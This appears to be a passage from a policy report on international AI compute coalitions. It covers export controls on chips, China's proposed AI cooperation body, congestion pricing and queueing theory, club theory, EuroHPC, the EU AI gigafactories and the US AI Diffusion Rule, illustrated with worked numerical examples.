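The best of these models are now strong competitors to the leading closed models. According to Caijing, Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes close to them and beats them in some areas. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a lot of hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, one copy fills 5,600 gigabytes, the combined memory of 70 H100s. Compressed to 4 bits, it fits on 18. But 70 H100s have a TPP of about 1.1 million, less than a tenth of the US threshold, so even a Chinese firm could rent that many abroad without the operator needing a licence under the new rule.

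Open-weight models replace the coalition's training compute but increase the demand for machines to run them. Suppose an undecided state values building its own models at 40 and having the capacity to run models at 60. A free model might give it 30 of the 40, while its few domestic chips give it only 15 of the 60. The state then has 45 without joining, and membership would add 55, of which 45 comes from running models. A coalition that wants to attract such states should offer them plenty of capacity for running models, and can be less generous with training clusters.

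Open-weight models may become a less reliable substitute, since developers have to keep training new ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Chinese firms have done well with less, but if Kratsios was right about Thailand, American chips helped to produce one of the best open-weight models. If Chinese firms lose their overseas clusters, the free models that other excluded countries rely on may fall further behind.

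### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. It is meant to widen access to AI and help countries that lack the capacity to develop it.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) compares China's proposed organization with 14 other international arrangements for governing AI. It finds that no established multilateral body combines the proposal's three main features: membership open to any sovereign state, no test of political values, and an agenda built around development. Western-led groups such as the Global Partnership on AI expect members to share a commitment to democracy and human rights. Governments that would fail such a test, or resent taking it, may well find the Chinese offer attractive.

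In June 2026 the Chinese proposal had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but apparently no money to buy chips and no rules for sharing them, so it had no compute to offer yet. One study gave each arrangement a point for having a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and the Chinese proposal scored one out of five. Most of the research team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the low score is unlikely to reflect hostility to the project.

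Open membership is easy to promise while the organisation has no chips to share. If it acquired 10,000 chips and 100 states joined, each state would get 100, far too few to train a large model. China would also have to take the chips from its own developers, who are short of them. Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe near-term shortage of AI chips for export.

The organisation could still affect an undecided state's decision. A state seems to give up little by joining, and the proposal as Guey and colleagues describe it would not stop a member from also joining an American-led coalition. The organisation becomes a rival to that coalition only if one side demands exclusivity. A government may also value the promise of future help. For example, if it sees a 20 per cent chance of getting compute it values at 50, the promise is worth 10 to it today.

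### Whether exclusion speeds up rival supply

Like Heim and Egan, critics of exclusion fear that it will push China to build up its own industry sooner. Tan also reports concern that foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid checking customers for Washington. NVIDIA argues that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers to American technology.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Chinese customers legally received about a million NVIDIA chips in 2024, most of them slowed to comply with export rules, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Many developers evidently preferred a weakened NVIDIA chip to a Chinese one when they could get it. When the United States stopped sales of NVIDIA's H20 in 2025, it removed one of Huawei's main competitors from the Chinese market.

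However, extra demand produces more chips only if factories can make them. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, a consultancy's analysis from August 2026, finds that China's models are improving faster than its chip factories. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, a customer who has lost access to a Malaysian cluster joins the queue without increasing this year's output. The extra demand may pay for new factories over several years, so exclusion is more likely to speed up supply in the long run than in the short run.

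China also had reasons to build its own industry regardless of cloud controls. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Creative Strategies expects China to accept slower chips and higher power use in return for more control. Beijing kept promoting domestic chips when the American H200 was on offer, which fits this view. A critic could answer that China had already learned from years of export controls not to depend on American suppliers. Both explanations are plausible, and the sales figures aren't enough to tell them apart.

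Tan also argues that the United States can cut off cloud access only once and may waste its leverage by acting early. Suppose access is worth 100 a year to China and its best alternative is worth 60, rising by 4 a year while China can rent and by 8 a year once it can't. If the coalition excludes China now, China loses 40 the first year, then 32, 24, 16 and 8, or 120 in all before the gap closes. If the coalition waits five years, the alternative is worth 80 by then, and China loses 20, then 12 and 4, or 36 in all.

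In this example, exclusion doubles the growth of rival supply, as critics fear, yet acting early still does more than three times as much damage as waiting. Waiting makes sense only if a given loss would matter over three times as much later, for instance in a military crisis. The calculation assumes the value of access stays at 100. If the coalition's machines improved by 8 a year, the gap would stay at 40, and faster growth in Chinese supply would not be enough to close it.

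## When one user's computing crowds out another's

When an operator refuses a non-member, it can offer those chips to someone else. How much members gain depends on how busy the machines were. A data centre is congested when one customer's work makes another's slower or more expensive, or prevents it from running.

### Queues, prices and limits

How congestion affects users depends on how the operator decides whose work gets priority. Shared supercomputers, such as those at universities and national laboratories, mostly use queues. A researcher submits a job, and scheduling software starts it once enough machines are free. Many centres also give each project a fixed number of computing hours, which stops one group from filling the queue.

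Commercial clouds mostly ration computing by price. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand hourly rates for four NVIDIA chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October 2026, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). Customers who find the new rates too expensive leave, so the rest do not have to queue.

AI services that run trained models for the public often charge a flat monthly fee. Because the fee doesn't rise when demand is high, they limit how much each subscriber can use. Anthropic, for example, added weekly limits to its paid Claude plans in August 2025.

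An operator can swap one of these forms for another without ending the shortage, and a badly chosen price makes it worse. Smidt (1968), in *Flexible Pricing of Computer Services*, criticised university computing centres for charging users the average cost of the service. This makes a centre cheapest when it is most crowded. If a centre costs $1,000 a day to run, a job costs $20 when there are 50 a day, which discourages people from using idle machines, but only about $10.50 when there are 95.

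### Why waits grow so fast near full capacity

Suppose a data centre works on one job at a time and can finish 100 a day on average. Jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. Call this capacity *c*, the number of jobs arriving each day *d*, and the average time from a job's arrival to its completion *W*.

A general result about queues, known as Little's law, gives the average number of jobs in the centre as *d* × *W*. If 50 jobs arrive each day and each stays for 0.02 days, there is one job in the centre on average. A new arrival therefore finds *dW* jobs ahead of it. Each of these takes 1/*c* of a day on average, and so does the new job itself. (The usual model makes job lengths random in such a way that a half-finished job is expected to need as long again as a fresh one.) So *W* = (*dW* + 1)/*c*. Multiplying by *c* and collecting the terms in *W* gives *W*(*c* − *d*) = 1, or

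*W* = 1/(*c* − *d*).

The average time depends on the gap between capacity and demand, and it rises steeply as that gap closes. Increasing demand from 50 to 90 jobs a day raises it from 29 minutes to 2.4 hours, and adding another five jobs a day doubles it.

Each user also slows down everyone else. One more job a day lengthens every stay by about 1/(*c* − *d*)². This affects *d* jobs a day, so the total delay to others is *d*/(*c* − *d*)². The last column of the table gives the cost of this delay, assuming that delaying one job by a day costs its owner $100.

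| Jobs a day, with capacity for 100 | Average time in the centre | Delay that one added job causes others | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 days | 0.02 days | $2 |
| 80 | 0.05 days | 0.2 days | $20 |
| 90 | 0.1 days | 0.9 days | $90 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 3.8 days | $380 |

At 50 jobs a day, a user causes others as much delay as it suffers itself, and at 95 it causes them 19 times the delay it suffers.

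### Charging for delay

People deciding whether to join a queue ignore the delay they cause others. In *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, Naor (1969) calculated how much the group loses as a result. In his model, a customer sees how many jobs are in the system before deciding whether to join. Suppose a finished job is worth $10, each hour in the system costs its owner $1, jobs take an hour on average, and an average of one arrives each hour. A customer who cares only about their own job will join if that brings the total to ten jobs or fewer. By Naor's formulas, customers together gain about $4.09 an hour if everyone chooses freely and $6 an hour if the system is limited to four jobs.

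A toll of a little over $5 would limit the system to four customers, because a fifth would no longer find it worth joining. But the toll would collect about $4 an hour and leave customers with only $2, less than they had without it. They benefit only if someone returns the money or spends it on them, as Naor assumes. The operator can instead refuse new jobs once four are in the system, which leaves customers the whole $6. Naor thought this would need careful explaining, because helping a group by turning its members away seems to contradict common sense.

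An operator that keeps the congestion tolls has a reason to set them too high. In this example, it would earn the most by charging $8, which would limit the queue to two jobs and leave customers with a combined gain of about 33 cents an hour. A coalition that lets private operators set the tolls should expect them to overcharge unless they have competitors.

Mendelson (1985), in *Pricing Computer Services*, studied shared computers whose users know the average delay and decide how much work to send. He showed that the best charge for a job is the cost of the delay it causes others, as in the table's last column. The charge leaves out the user's own delay because the user already bears it. Mendelson argued that users react only to their own wait, in reply to managers who had said that congestion needs no charge because long waits drive people away. At 90 jobs a day, a user's own wait is a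 tenth of the total delay they cause.

His analysis also covers how much capacity to buy. Suppose users send 90 jobs a day, a day's delay still costs $100, and each unit of capacity (enough for one job a day) costs $10 a day. The total cost is lowest with a capacity of 120, which leaves the machines idle a quarter of the time. The machines cost $1,200 a day, and there are three jobs in the centre on average, so delays cost another $300 a day. The right congestion charge is $10 a job, which brings in $900 a day. The centre then loses $300 a day, the same as the cost of the delays, and Mendelson proved that this holds generally when each unit of capacity costs the same. If the centre raised its charge to break even, it would drive away work worth doing. A coalition that priced its compute this way would have to cover the loss with membership fees or taxes.

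### Training runs don't queue like short jobs

These results come from a simple model, and a real AI data centre differs from it in ways that matter to a coalition. Crowding causes much less waiting in a large pool of chips than on a single machine. If 1,000 chips are 95 per cent busy with small jobs that need one chip each, only about 7 per cent of jobs have to wait. Requests to finished models are roughly like these small jobs.

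At the other extreme, a training run that needs all 1,000 chips for 90 days makes the whole cluster work as a single machine again. If such runs arrived at random and filled 80 per cent of the cluster's time, the formula would give an average of 450 days from request to completion. A formula better suited to runs that all last exactly 90 days gives 270. Neither figure is realistic, because nobody would join such a queue. Developers book a cluster months ahead or go elsewhere, and once one of them has it, a congestion charge comes too late to help the others. Members would therefore have to decide by rules or bargaining who gets which dates.

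Congestion may also slow jobs down instead of delaying their start. *Pricing Diffserv*, a paper on pricing differentiated information services, describes the typical system as one that accepts every request and processes all of them more slowly. Users can't see a queue and decide to leave, as they can in Naor's model, so an operator would have to tell them how busy the system is or charge them for congestion.

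Naor also warned that his toll might be wrong if the reward depended on how many people used the service. In some of these cases the best policy is to subsidise newcomers. This could apply to a coalition whose members share software or research, since each new user might make the others' computing more useful. But sharing a tool takes up no chips, so a coalition could encourage sharing and still charge for crowding.

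### How scarce compute is in late 2026

For most of 2026, compute was scarce and getting more expensive. According to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), an index from the start-up Liquid Compute put the hourly rent for a B300, one of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, at $4.55 in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. That is a 70 per cent rise, at a time when a newer model would normally be getting cheaper.

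Older chips held their value too. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of NVIDIA's November earnings call, reports that customers are renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at twice the original price, and that cloud companies are running at full load. NVIDIA sells the chips and benefits when demand looks endless, but the reported rise in B300 rents, over 60 per cent since launch, is close to Liquid Compute's figure.

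Rental prices are hard to compare because there is no single market. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate in a small sample was $3.53. The gap is wider for the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 for late November, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's price that week. Whether prices rise or fall within one index is therefore better evidence than the price level in any of them.

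Cloud companies have also been short of buildings and electricity. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that it expected to lack capacity until at least the middle of 2026, although it had just spent $34.9 billion on capital investment in three months. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at about that time that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts then stood at $392 billion, but this is limited evidence of scarcity because it covers years of future service and includes office software as well as rented machines.

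Chips are slow to arrive too. Stan cites a Taiwanese newspaper's report that new B300 orders take 26 to 40 weeks. Orders for the GB300, a system that combines the same generation of GPU with NVIDIA's own CPUs, take 14 to 26 weeks.

Liquid Compute's hourly price for a B300 fell 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". A user-uploaded article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%！中国公司合法远程租用位于他国英伟达芯片被堵死* (2026), reports a much larger fall of 30 to 40 per cent in multi-year rents, but gives no source for the figure. Long leases might have fallen further than hourly rents if buyers expected the glut to last, but the 7 per cent figure is better supported. EconoTimes found that H100, H200 and B200 rents were still rising in the last week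 of November, which suggests that the surplus was mostly in B300s.

### Whether shutting outsiders out frees capacity

The loosening began just as the US remote-access rule cut off many Chinese customers, so it offers an early test of the claim that a coalition gives its members more compute simply by keeping others out.

The claim is right when the machines are full and their number is fixed. Suppose outsiders send 15 of the 95 jobs that the data centre with capacity for 100 receives each day. Without them, the average time falls from 4.8 hours to 1.2. Members would probably use some of the room for more work of their own. If they added ten jobs a day, the average time would rise to 2.4 hours, but they would get ten more results a day.

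When the machines are half idle, members gain little. If the same centre receives 50 jobs a day and loses 15 of them, the average time per job falls from 29 minutes to 22. But fewer jobs then share the operator's costs. If the centre costs $1,000 a day to run and charges everyone the average cost, the price per job rises from $20 to almost $29.

Over a longer period the number of chips isn't fixed, because outsiders' rent helps to pay for them. Excluding outsiders therefore helps members only if the operator cuts fewer chips from its plans than outsiders would have used. Suppose an operator plans a data centre with 1,000 chips, of which members would rent 700 and outsiders 300. If it loses the outsiders before construction and builds 250 fewer chips, members have 750, which is 50 more than planned, but if it can no longer justify a large power connection and builds 400 fewer, they have only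 600.

The first weeks of the US rule fit the short-run story fairly well. Operators in Asia that had been serving Chinese companies offered their spare capacity to customers in the United States and Western Europe, according to Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, quoted in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). The article also relays a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres with Chinese tenants. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19, which saves a customer renting 1,000 of them for 90 days about $1.1 million on a bill of $16.7 million. Some of the fall may have had other causes, such as new machines coming into service, and no one has yet separated their effects.

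The longer-run worry is most serious in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32 per cent of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, a share that would rise to 63 per cent if every unknown tenant were Chinese. Most of the region's operators build data centres for tenants and rely mainly on bank loans, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent. The largest American cloud companies build far more for their own use and can use their own cash or issue bonds. Losing Chinese customers could therefore stop projects in Malaysia, but should do little to slow construction in the United States.

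Malaysia has a lot at stake. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), and nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has told partners in the region that it is temporarily suspending shipments.

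The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $7.19 an hour each, that would rent about 200,000 B300 chips for a year. Factories will still make the chips, and delayed business may still go ahead, so the figure doesn't measure chips lost to the world.

How much coalition members gain from excluding a user depends largely on which part of a data centre is in short supply. If it is chips, cancelling a project in Johor frees its chips for others, including members with powered buildings waiting. Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said the day after the rule came out that demand far exceeded supply, which suggests that such chips would sell quickly. If buildings and power are scarce, as Nadella described, members cannot use the cancelled project's power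 connection and have nowhere to plug in the extra chips. A coalition would gain most from exclusion if it had been preparing sites in advance.

A quota would let cloud operators keep some of their revenue from outsiders. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that, before the rule, NVIDIA had already begun to require overseas cloud partners to serve at least 51 per cent non-Chinese customers. An operator with 1,000 chips could then have rented 490 of them to Chinese firms and used those contracts to raise a loan. This would be a sensible compromise for a coalition that only wanted to protect its members from crowding, but it would give outsiders far too much computing power if the coalition wanted to hold back their AI development, since 490 B300s do the work of well over 1,000 H100s.

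### Whether new supply will end the shortage

Some readers will conclude from these figures that congestion is temporary. Companies are building data centres quickly, so in a few years everyone might have the uncrowded machines that a coalition promises its members.

Economic theory partly supports this objection. *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures*, which extends Mendelson's analysis, finds that as computing becomes cheaper, organisations buy more of it to save their users' time. In the best arrangement, delays never cost more than the machines do. In the example with 90 jobs a day, delays cost $300 and machines $1,200. If the price of capacity halved, it would be best to buy enough for about 132 jobs a day instead of 120, and the cost of delays would fall to about $212. Some congestion would remain because removing the last of it costs more than it is worth.

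This reasoning assumes that an organisation can buy as much capacity as it wants at the going price, and in 2026 it often could not. Cheaper computing has also attracted more work. According to DoNews' summary, the cost of a token fell by nearly 60 per cent between May and November while cloud companies stayed at full capacity. If the whole drop came from models needing less computing per token, customers were using about two and a half times as many tokens from the same chips by November.

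Fast growth in demand doesn't cause a shortage by itself, since operators can see it coming and build for it, but they have to guess how fast it will be. Suppose they expect demand to grow by 60 per cent a year, and a new data centre takes two years from decision to opening. If demand grows by 80 per cent a year instead, demand will be 27 per cent above capacity when the building opens. If it grows by 40 per cent, nearly a quarter of the machines will stand idle. An operator that already has a powered building needs only chips, which arrive in 40 weeks, so its forecast has less time to go wrong. If demand grows by 80 per cent a year, it will exceed that operator's capacity by about 9 per cent when the chips arrive.

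On this account, shortages and gluts are both likely as long as demand is hard to predict, and a government can make it harder to predict by changing who may rent. A right to use the coalition's machines would be worth a great deal to members in a year when operators had underestimated demand, and much less in a year of surplus, when members could rent the same chips cheaply on the open market.

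## How many members to admit, and how to divide the capacity

The value of the right to use shared machines also depends on how many others hold it. Each new member lowers the others' bills but lengthens their waits, and Buchanan's theory gives a way to weigh the savings against the delays. It offers less guidance on how a coalition should divide the machines among states that pay different amounts and want different things.

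### Buchanan's two conditions

Let *X* be the capacity of a shared facility, *n* the number of members and *C*(*X*) the facility's cost, which the members split equally. Each member gets a benefit *b*(*X*, *n*), which rises with capacity and falls as more members join. A member's net gain is *b*(*X*, *n*) − *C*(*X*)/*n*. Two conditions hold when this gain is at its maximum, one for how much capacity to build and one for how many members to admit.

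The building condition is *n* × ∂*b*/∂*X* = *C*′(*X*). One more unit of capacity helps every member, so the members add up its value to each of them and keep building until that sum falls to the cost of another unit.

The coalition should admit newcomers until the cut in each member's bill from one more joining equals the benefit each loses to extra crowding. This condition is *C*(*X*)/*n*² = −∂*b*/∂*n*.

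Suppose a facility with a capacity of 20 costs 90 a day. With *n* members, crowding costs each member 10/(20 − *n*), which rises sharply as *n* approaches 20, as waits do in a queue near full capacity.

| Members | Share of the cost | Crowding | Total per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 15 | 6.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 16 | 5.63 | 2.50 | 8.13 |
| 18 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Fifteen is best. A sixteenth member would save each of the others 0.38 and cost them 0.50 in crowding.

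If each unit of capacity costs 4.5, those 15 members meet the building condition for a twenty-first unit, which lowers each member's crowding from 2 to 1.67 and is worth 5 to the group. They should stop there, because a twenty-second would be worth only 3.6.

But with 21 units the coalition has room for a sixteenth member, and with 16 members it has a use for a twenty-second unit. Essential Scholars explains that Buchanan solved for the size of the facility and the size of the club together because each depends on the other. In this example, each increase in one justifies an increase in the other, without limit.

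### Why larger pools cost less

If two of these clubs merge, they have a capacity of 40, a cost of 180 a day and crowding of 10/(40 − *n*). With all 30 members, each still pays 6, but crowding falls from 2 to 1. The best size is about 32 members, where the total cost per member is about 6.9.

Pooling helps because members are rarely all busy at once. Suppose each member uses 30 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and wants enough chips to cover a peak two standard deviations above the average. A member on its own needs 60 chips. Twenty members whose peaks are unrelated need about 734 in total, or 37 each, and 80 such members need about 33 each. If all of them peak together, they need 60 each and pooling saves nothing. A coalition spread over several time zones would therefore benefit more from a shared pool than one in a single region.

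In the earlier example, if members always build the right capacity, the cost to each of *n* members is 4.5 + 13.4/√*n*. This cost is 8.0 with 15 members and 5.8 with 100, and it keeps falling as more members join, so the best club size has no upper limit.

The formula assumes that every unit of capacity costs the same, which is doubtful when chips are scarce. It also leaves out the fact that a larger coalition is harder to guard, because a barred customer can apply in more places. At the 95 per cent catch rate assumed earlier, the customer's chance of getting in somewhere rises from 54 per cent with 15 members to 81 per cent with 32. Going from 15 members to 32 saves each member about 1.1 a day, and a coalition worried about frontier training might well decline that saving.

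### Who gains from the next member

When nobody can get more chips, members and applicants have conflicting interests over admission. Suppose fifteen states share a fixed capacity of 20, and uncrowded access is worth 50 a day to each state. A sixteenth state would gain 47.5 a day before paying anything, while the other fifteen would lose a total of 7.5 from extra crowding. If costs were split equally, the new member would pay only 5.63, which is less than the others would lose, so they would vote against admitting it.

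Buchanan's admission condition supports them, because it maximises the gain of the average member and gives no weight to states left outside. The members could do better by charging the newcomer more than an equal share, since at any fee above 7.5 their bills fall by more than their losses from crowding rise. On this basis the facility has room for 18 states, because the nineteenth would impose a loss of 90 on the others and could not afford to compensate them.

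Fixed sizes can also leave some states without a club. If 20 states qualify and 15 of them form a club of the best size, the other five could build an identical facility, but it would cost them 18.7 each, so they would outbid a member for its place. If the 20 states instead split into two clubs of ten, each state would pay 10, but any five members of one club could move to the other, where all 15 would then pay 8 each.

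A single club of 20 with a capacity of 27 avoids these problems, at about 7.5 each. A coalition should therefore admit every state it trusts if it can add capacity. If it can't, it will leave out some qualified states, which are the obvious recruits for a rival such as China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

### Members that differ

So far every member has sent the same amount of work. Suppose instead that one large state sends five units a day and ten small states send one each, 15 in all. If the eleven states split the cost of 90 equally, each pays 8.18, and the large state pays a fifth as much per unit as the small states. If they pay by use, the rate is 6 a unit, so the large state pays 30 and each small one pays 6. A small state that could rent similar machines elsewhere for 7 would leave if fees were equal but stay if members paid by use.

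Buchanan had unequal members in mind. According to Marciano's *Retrospectives* article, he saw clubs as a way to let each person pay the amount they want to pay for a shared good. That amount is hard to find out, because a state that expects its fee to depend on its answer has an incentive to understate how much it values access. The coalition can more easily measure how much compute each state uses.

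Fraser and Hollander, in *On Membership in Clubs*, count the telephone system among club goods. Telephone companies have traditionally charged a fixed rental for the line and a price for each call. A practical compromise for a compute coalition would be to do the same, with a membership fee towards the fixed costs and a congestion charge for each job.

### EuroHPC, a compute club in operation

Europe already has something close to such a club in the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and participating states and allocates time on them. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) raised the Union's maximum contribution from about €3.1 billion to €4.1 billion. The participating states must together at least match the Union's contribution.

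Under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running the largest machines, and up to 35 per cent for mid-range ones. The host state, or a group of states that has agreed to share the machine, pays the rest. Each side gets machine time in proportion to its contribution.

Suppose a large machine has 100 hours of computing time and the Union has paid half. The host state receives 50 hours to use as it likes. EuroHPC controls the other 50 and may sell at most ten of them for commercial work at market prices. It gives most of the rest away to projects that expert reviewers have approved. Access is free for public-sector users, companies doing EU-funded research and, where appropriate, small firms working on their own innovations. Most free users have to publish what they learn, though small firms do not. The Union can also claim time directly for emergencies or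 its security and defence.

This division favours host states. Their researchers can use the national half and also compete for the Union's half, while researchers from a state without a machine can only compete for the Union's half. EuroHPC's governing board monitors how much time goes to each country and may propose extra training for users who lack the skills to compete, but the regulation sets no national quotas.

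Users qualify if they live or are established in an EU state or a country associated with the relevant EU programmes. The board can admit users from anywhere else in "duly justified cases". Because the test covers location but not ownership, a Chinese company's laboratory in Munich could apparently apply, although the US remote-access rule would treat it as Chinese. The 2021 regulation was written for open science, and a coalition with security aims would need to add an ownership test.

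Any state that helps to buy machines may expect to keep using them after it leaves the coalition. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* states that users in the United Kingdom remained eligible for the machines bought under Horizon 2020, an EU research programme that began before Brexit. If the coalition agrees to such continued access, it gives up some of its power to exclude non-members.

EuroHPC had awarded more than 145 million node-hours by the end of 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A node is one of the servers that make up a supercomputer. If each node held four chips, a 90-day run on 1,000 chips would take 540,000 node-hours, so the total awarded would cover about 270 such runs.

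We cannot tell from that figure how oversubscribed the machines are, because that depends on how many hours applicants requested and did not get. Even a count of those requests would be hard to interpret, because the time is free and an applicant who expects reviewers to halve every request will ask for double. The signs of a shortage are indirect. Large AI projects have to compete before an expert panel at fixed dates, and the 2026 regulation refers to "ever-growing demand". The regulation also lets states lend EuroHPC their spare machine time, but the loan does not count towards what they owe, so they have little reason to do so.

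### The AI gigafactories

The 2026 regulation also provides for AI gigafactories, data centres for developing and running very large models. Under the regulation, each is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful of EuroHPC's existing AI sites, known as AI factories. Bidding opened on 30 July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

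The EU raised the number of sites to seven after strong interest from bidders. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors. As of July, only about €1 billion of this had been committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

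The Union pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, or promises to buy machine time of the same value. One or more states must at least match this. A consortium of companies and other investors covers the rest of the capital cost and all running costs. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the tender's description of a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" and gives the Commission's estimate of at least €4–5 billion per site.

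Suppose the computing infrastructure in one gigafactory costs €4 billion. At the maximum rate, the Union pays €680 million, the states pay the same, and the consortium pays €2.64 billion. Public funders get computing time in proportion to their share of the capital cost, so the Union and the states together get 34 per cent. If running costs add €2 billion over five years, they will have paid only 23 per cent of the total cost. EuroHPC avoids this mismatch for its large supercomputers by counting running costs as well. The consortium will have to recover the difference from the customers who rent its two thirds, and investors may hesitate if those customers can rent more cheaply elsewhere.

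The law is stricter about outsiders' access to the gigafactories than to the supercomputers. A body made up of the public funders must approve any access deal with a foreign entity that might raise concerns about the EU's security or autonomy. The EU can also sign agreements that open the gigafactories to firms from a particular country, with eligibility depending on who controls a firm as well as where it is. Because the chips are American, a gigafactory would also need a US licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese developer.

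### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the United States tried to sort the world into groups with different rights to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, favoured 18 destinations besides the United States, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It kept a presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, and put everyone else in a middle tier with capped chip imports.

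| Who | Cap in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| A small buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| A middle-tier country, 2025–27 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, after its government gave assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| An approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

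The small buyer's allowance belonged to the ultimate parent and covered shipments from all suppliers, so a company could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. An approved company's chips did not count against the national cap, so the cap mattered most in countries that had no approved company. By 2027 one approved company could have held more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed. To be approved, a company had to meet strict security requirements and stop depending on advanced chips from D:5 suppliers. If it came from a middle-tier country, its government also needed an arrangement with the United States.

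The rule also treated training models differently from running them. Approved companies could rent machines to middle-tier customers to run models, but needed permission to train the most advanced closed models for them. Middle-tier customers would have had much of the practical use of American compute but little help in building a frontier model of their own.

Every middle-tier country got the same cap, whatever its size. India's came to about one H100 for every 28,000 people, and Malta's to one for every 11. Malta could not transfer what it did not need to another country, because a cap only limits what a country may buy and gives it nothing to trade.

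The list of favoured countries also divided an existing alliance, the EU, by including ten members and leaving out the other 17. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) lists 13 sites for the first European AI factories, and six of them are in countries the rule would have capped, including Poland and Austria. Chips bought for a joint European project would have counted against the host country's quota.

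The European Commission objected at once to limits on some of its member states, and NVIDIA warned that the rule would harm innovation and growth. The new administration dropped the rule in May 2025, complaining that it had downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026 and noted that it had never been enforced. We therefore can't know whether the caps would have held, but the rule did diplomatic damage before any cap took effect. Much of that damage was probably avoidable, since a published test that any state could pass would have given Poland something to work towards.

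The idea of ranking countries has survived in a weaker form. The November 2026 rule includes a warning that the United States may downgrade a country's export-control status if that country tolerates evasion, which at least ties its rank to its conduct.

### Four ways to divide capacity

These schemes draw on four basic rules for dividing machine time, and each tends to drive a different group away.

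| Rule | What it rewards | Whom it tends to drive away | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Money put in | Poor states, which get little | Host states' share of EuroHPC machines |
| Equal shares | Membership itself | Large contributors | The Diffusion Rule's national caps, though these only set limits |
| Merit | Strong proposals | States whose applicants rarely win | Most of the Union's share of EuroHPC |
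| Price | Ability and willingness to pay | Public researchers and young firms | Commercial clouds |

Dividing capacity equally can break up a coalition, even though it looks fair. Suppose three states, Ana, Bela and Cora, buy 12,000 chips together and pay 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the cost. Each chip would cost them 20 per cent more if they bought alone, so the same money would get Ana 6,000 chips, Bela 3,000 and Cora 1,000. An equal share of the joint purchase is 4,000 chips, so Ana would get more by buying alone.

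An equal division gives each state 4,000 chips. Ana leaves, since it can buy 6,000 on its own. If the other two keep the bulk price, they can still buy 4,800 chips, or 2,400 each, so Bela leaves as well. Cora ends up with 1,000 chips, fewer than the 1,200 it would have had under division by contribution.

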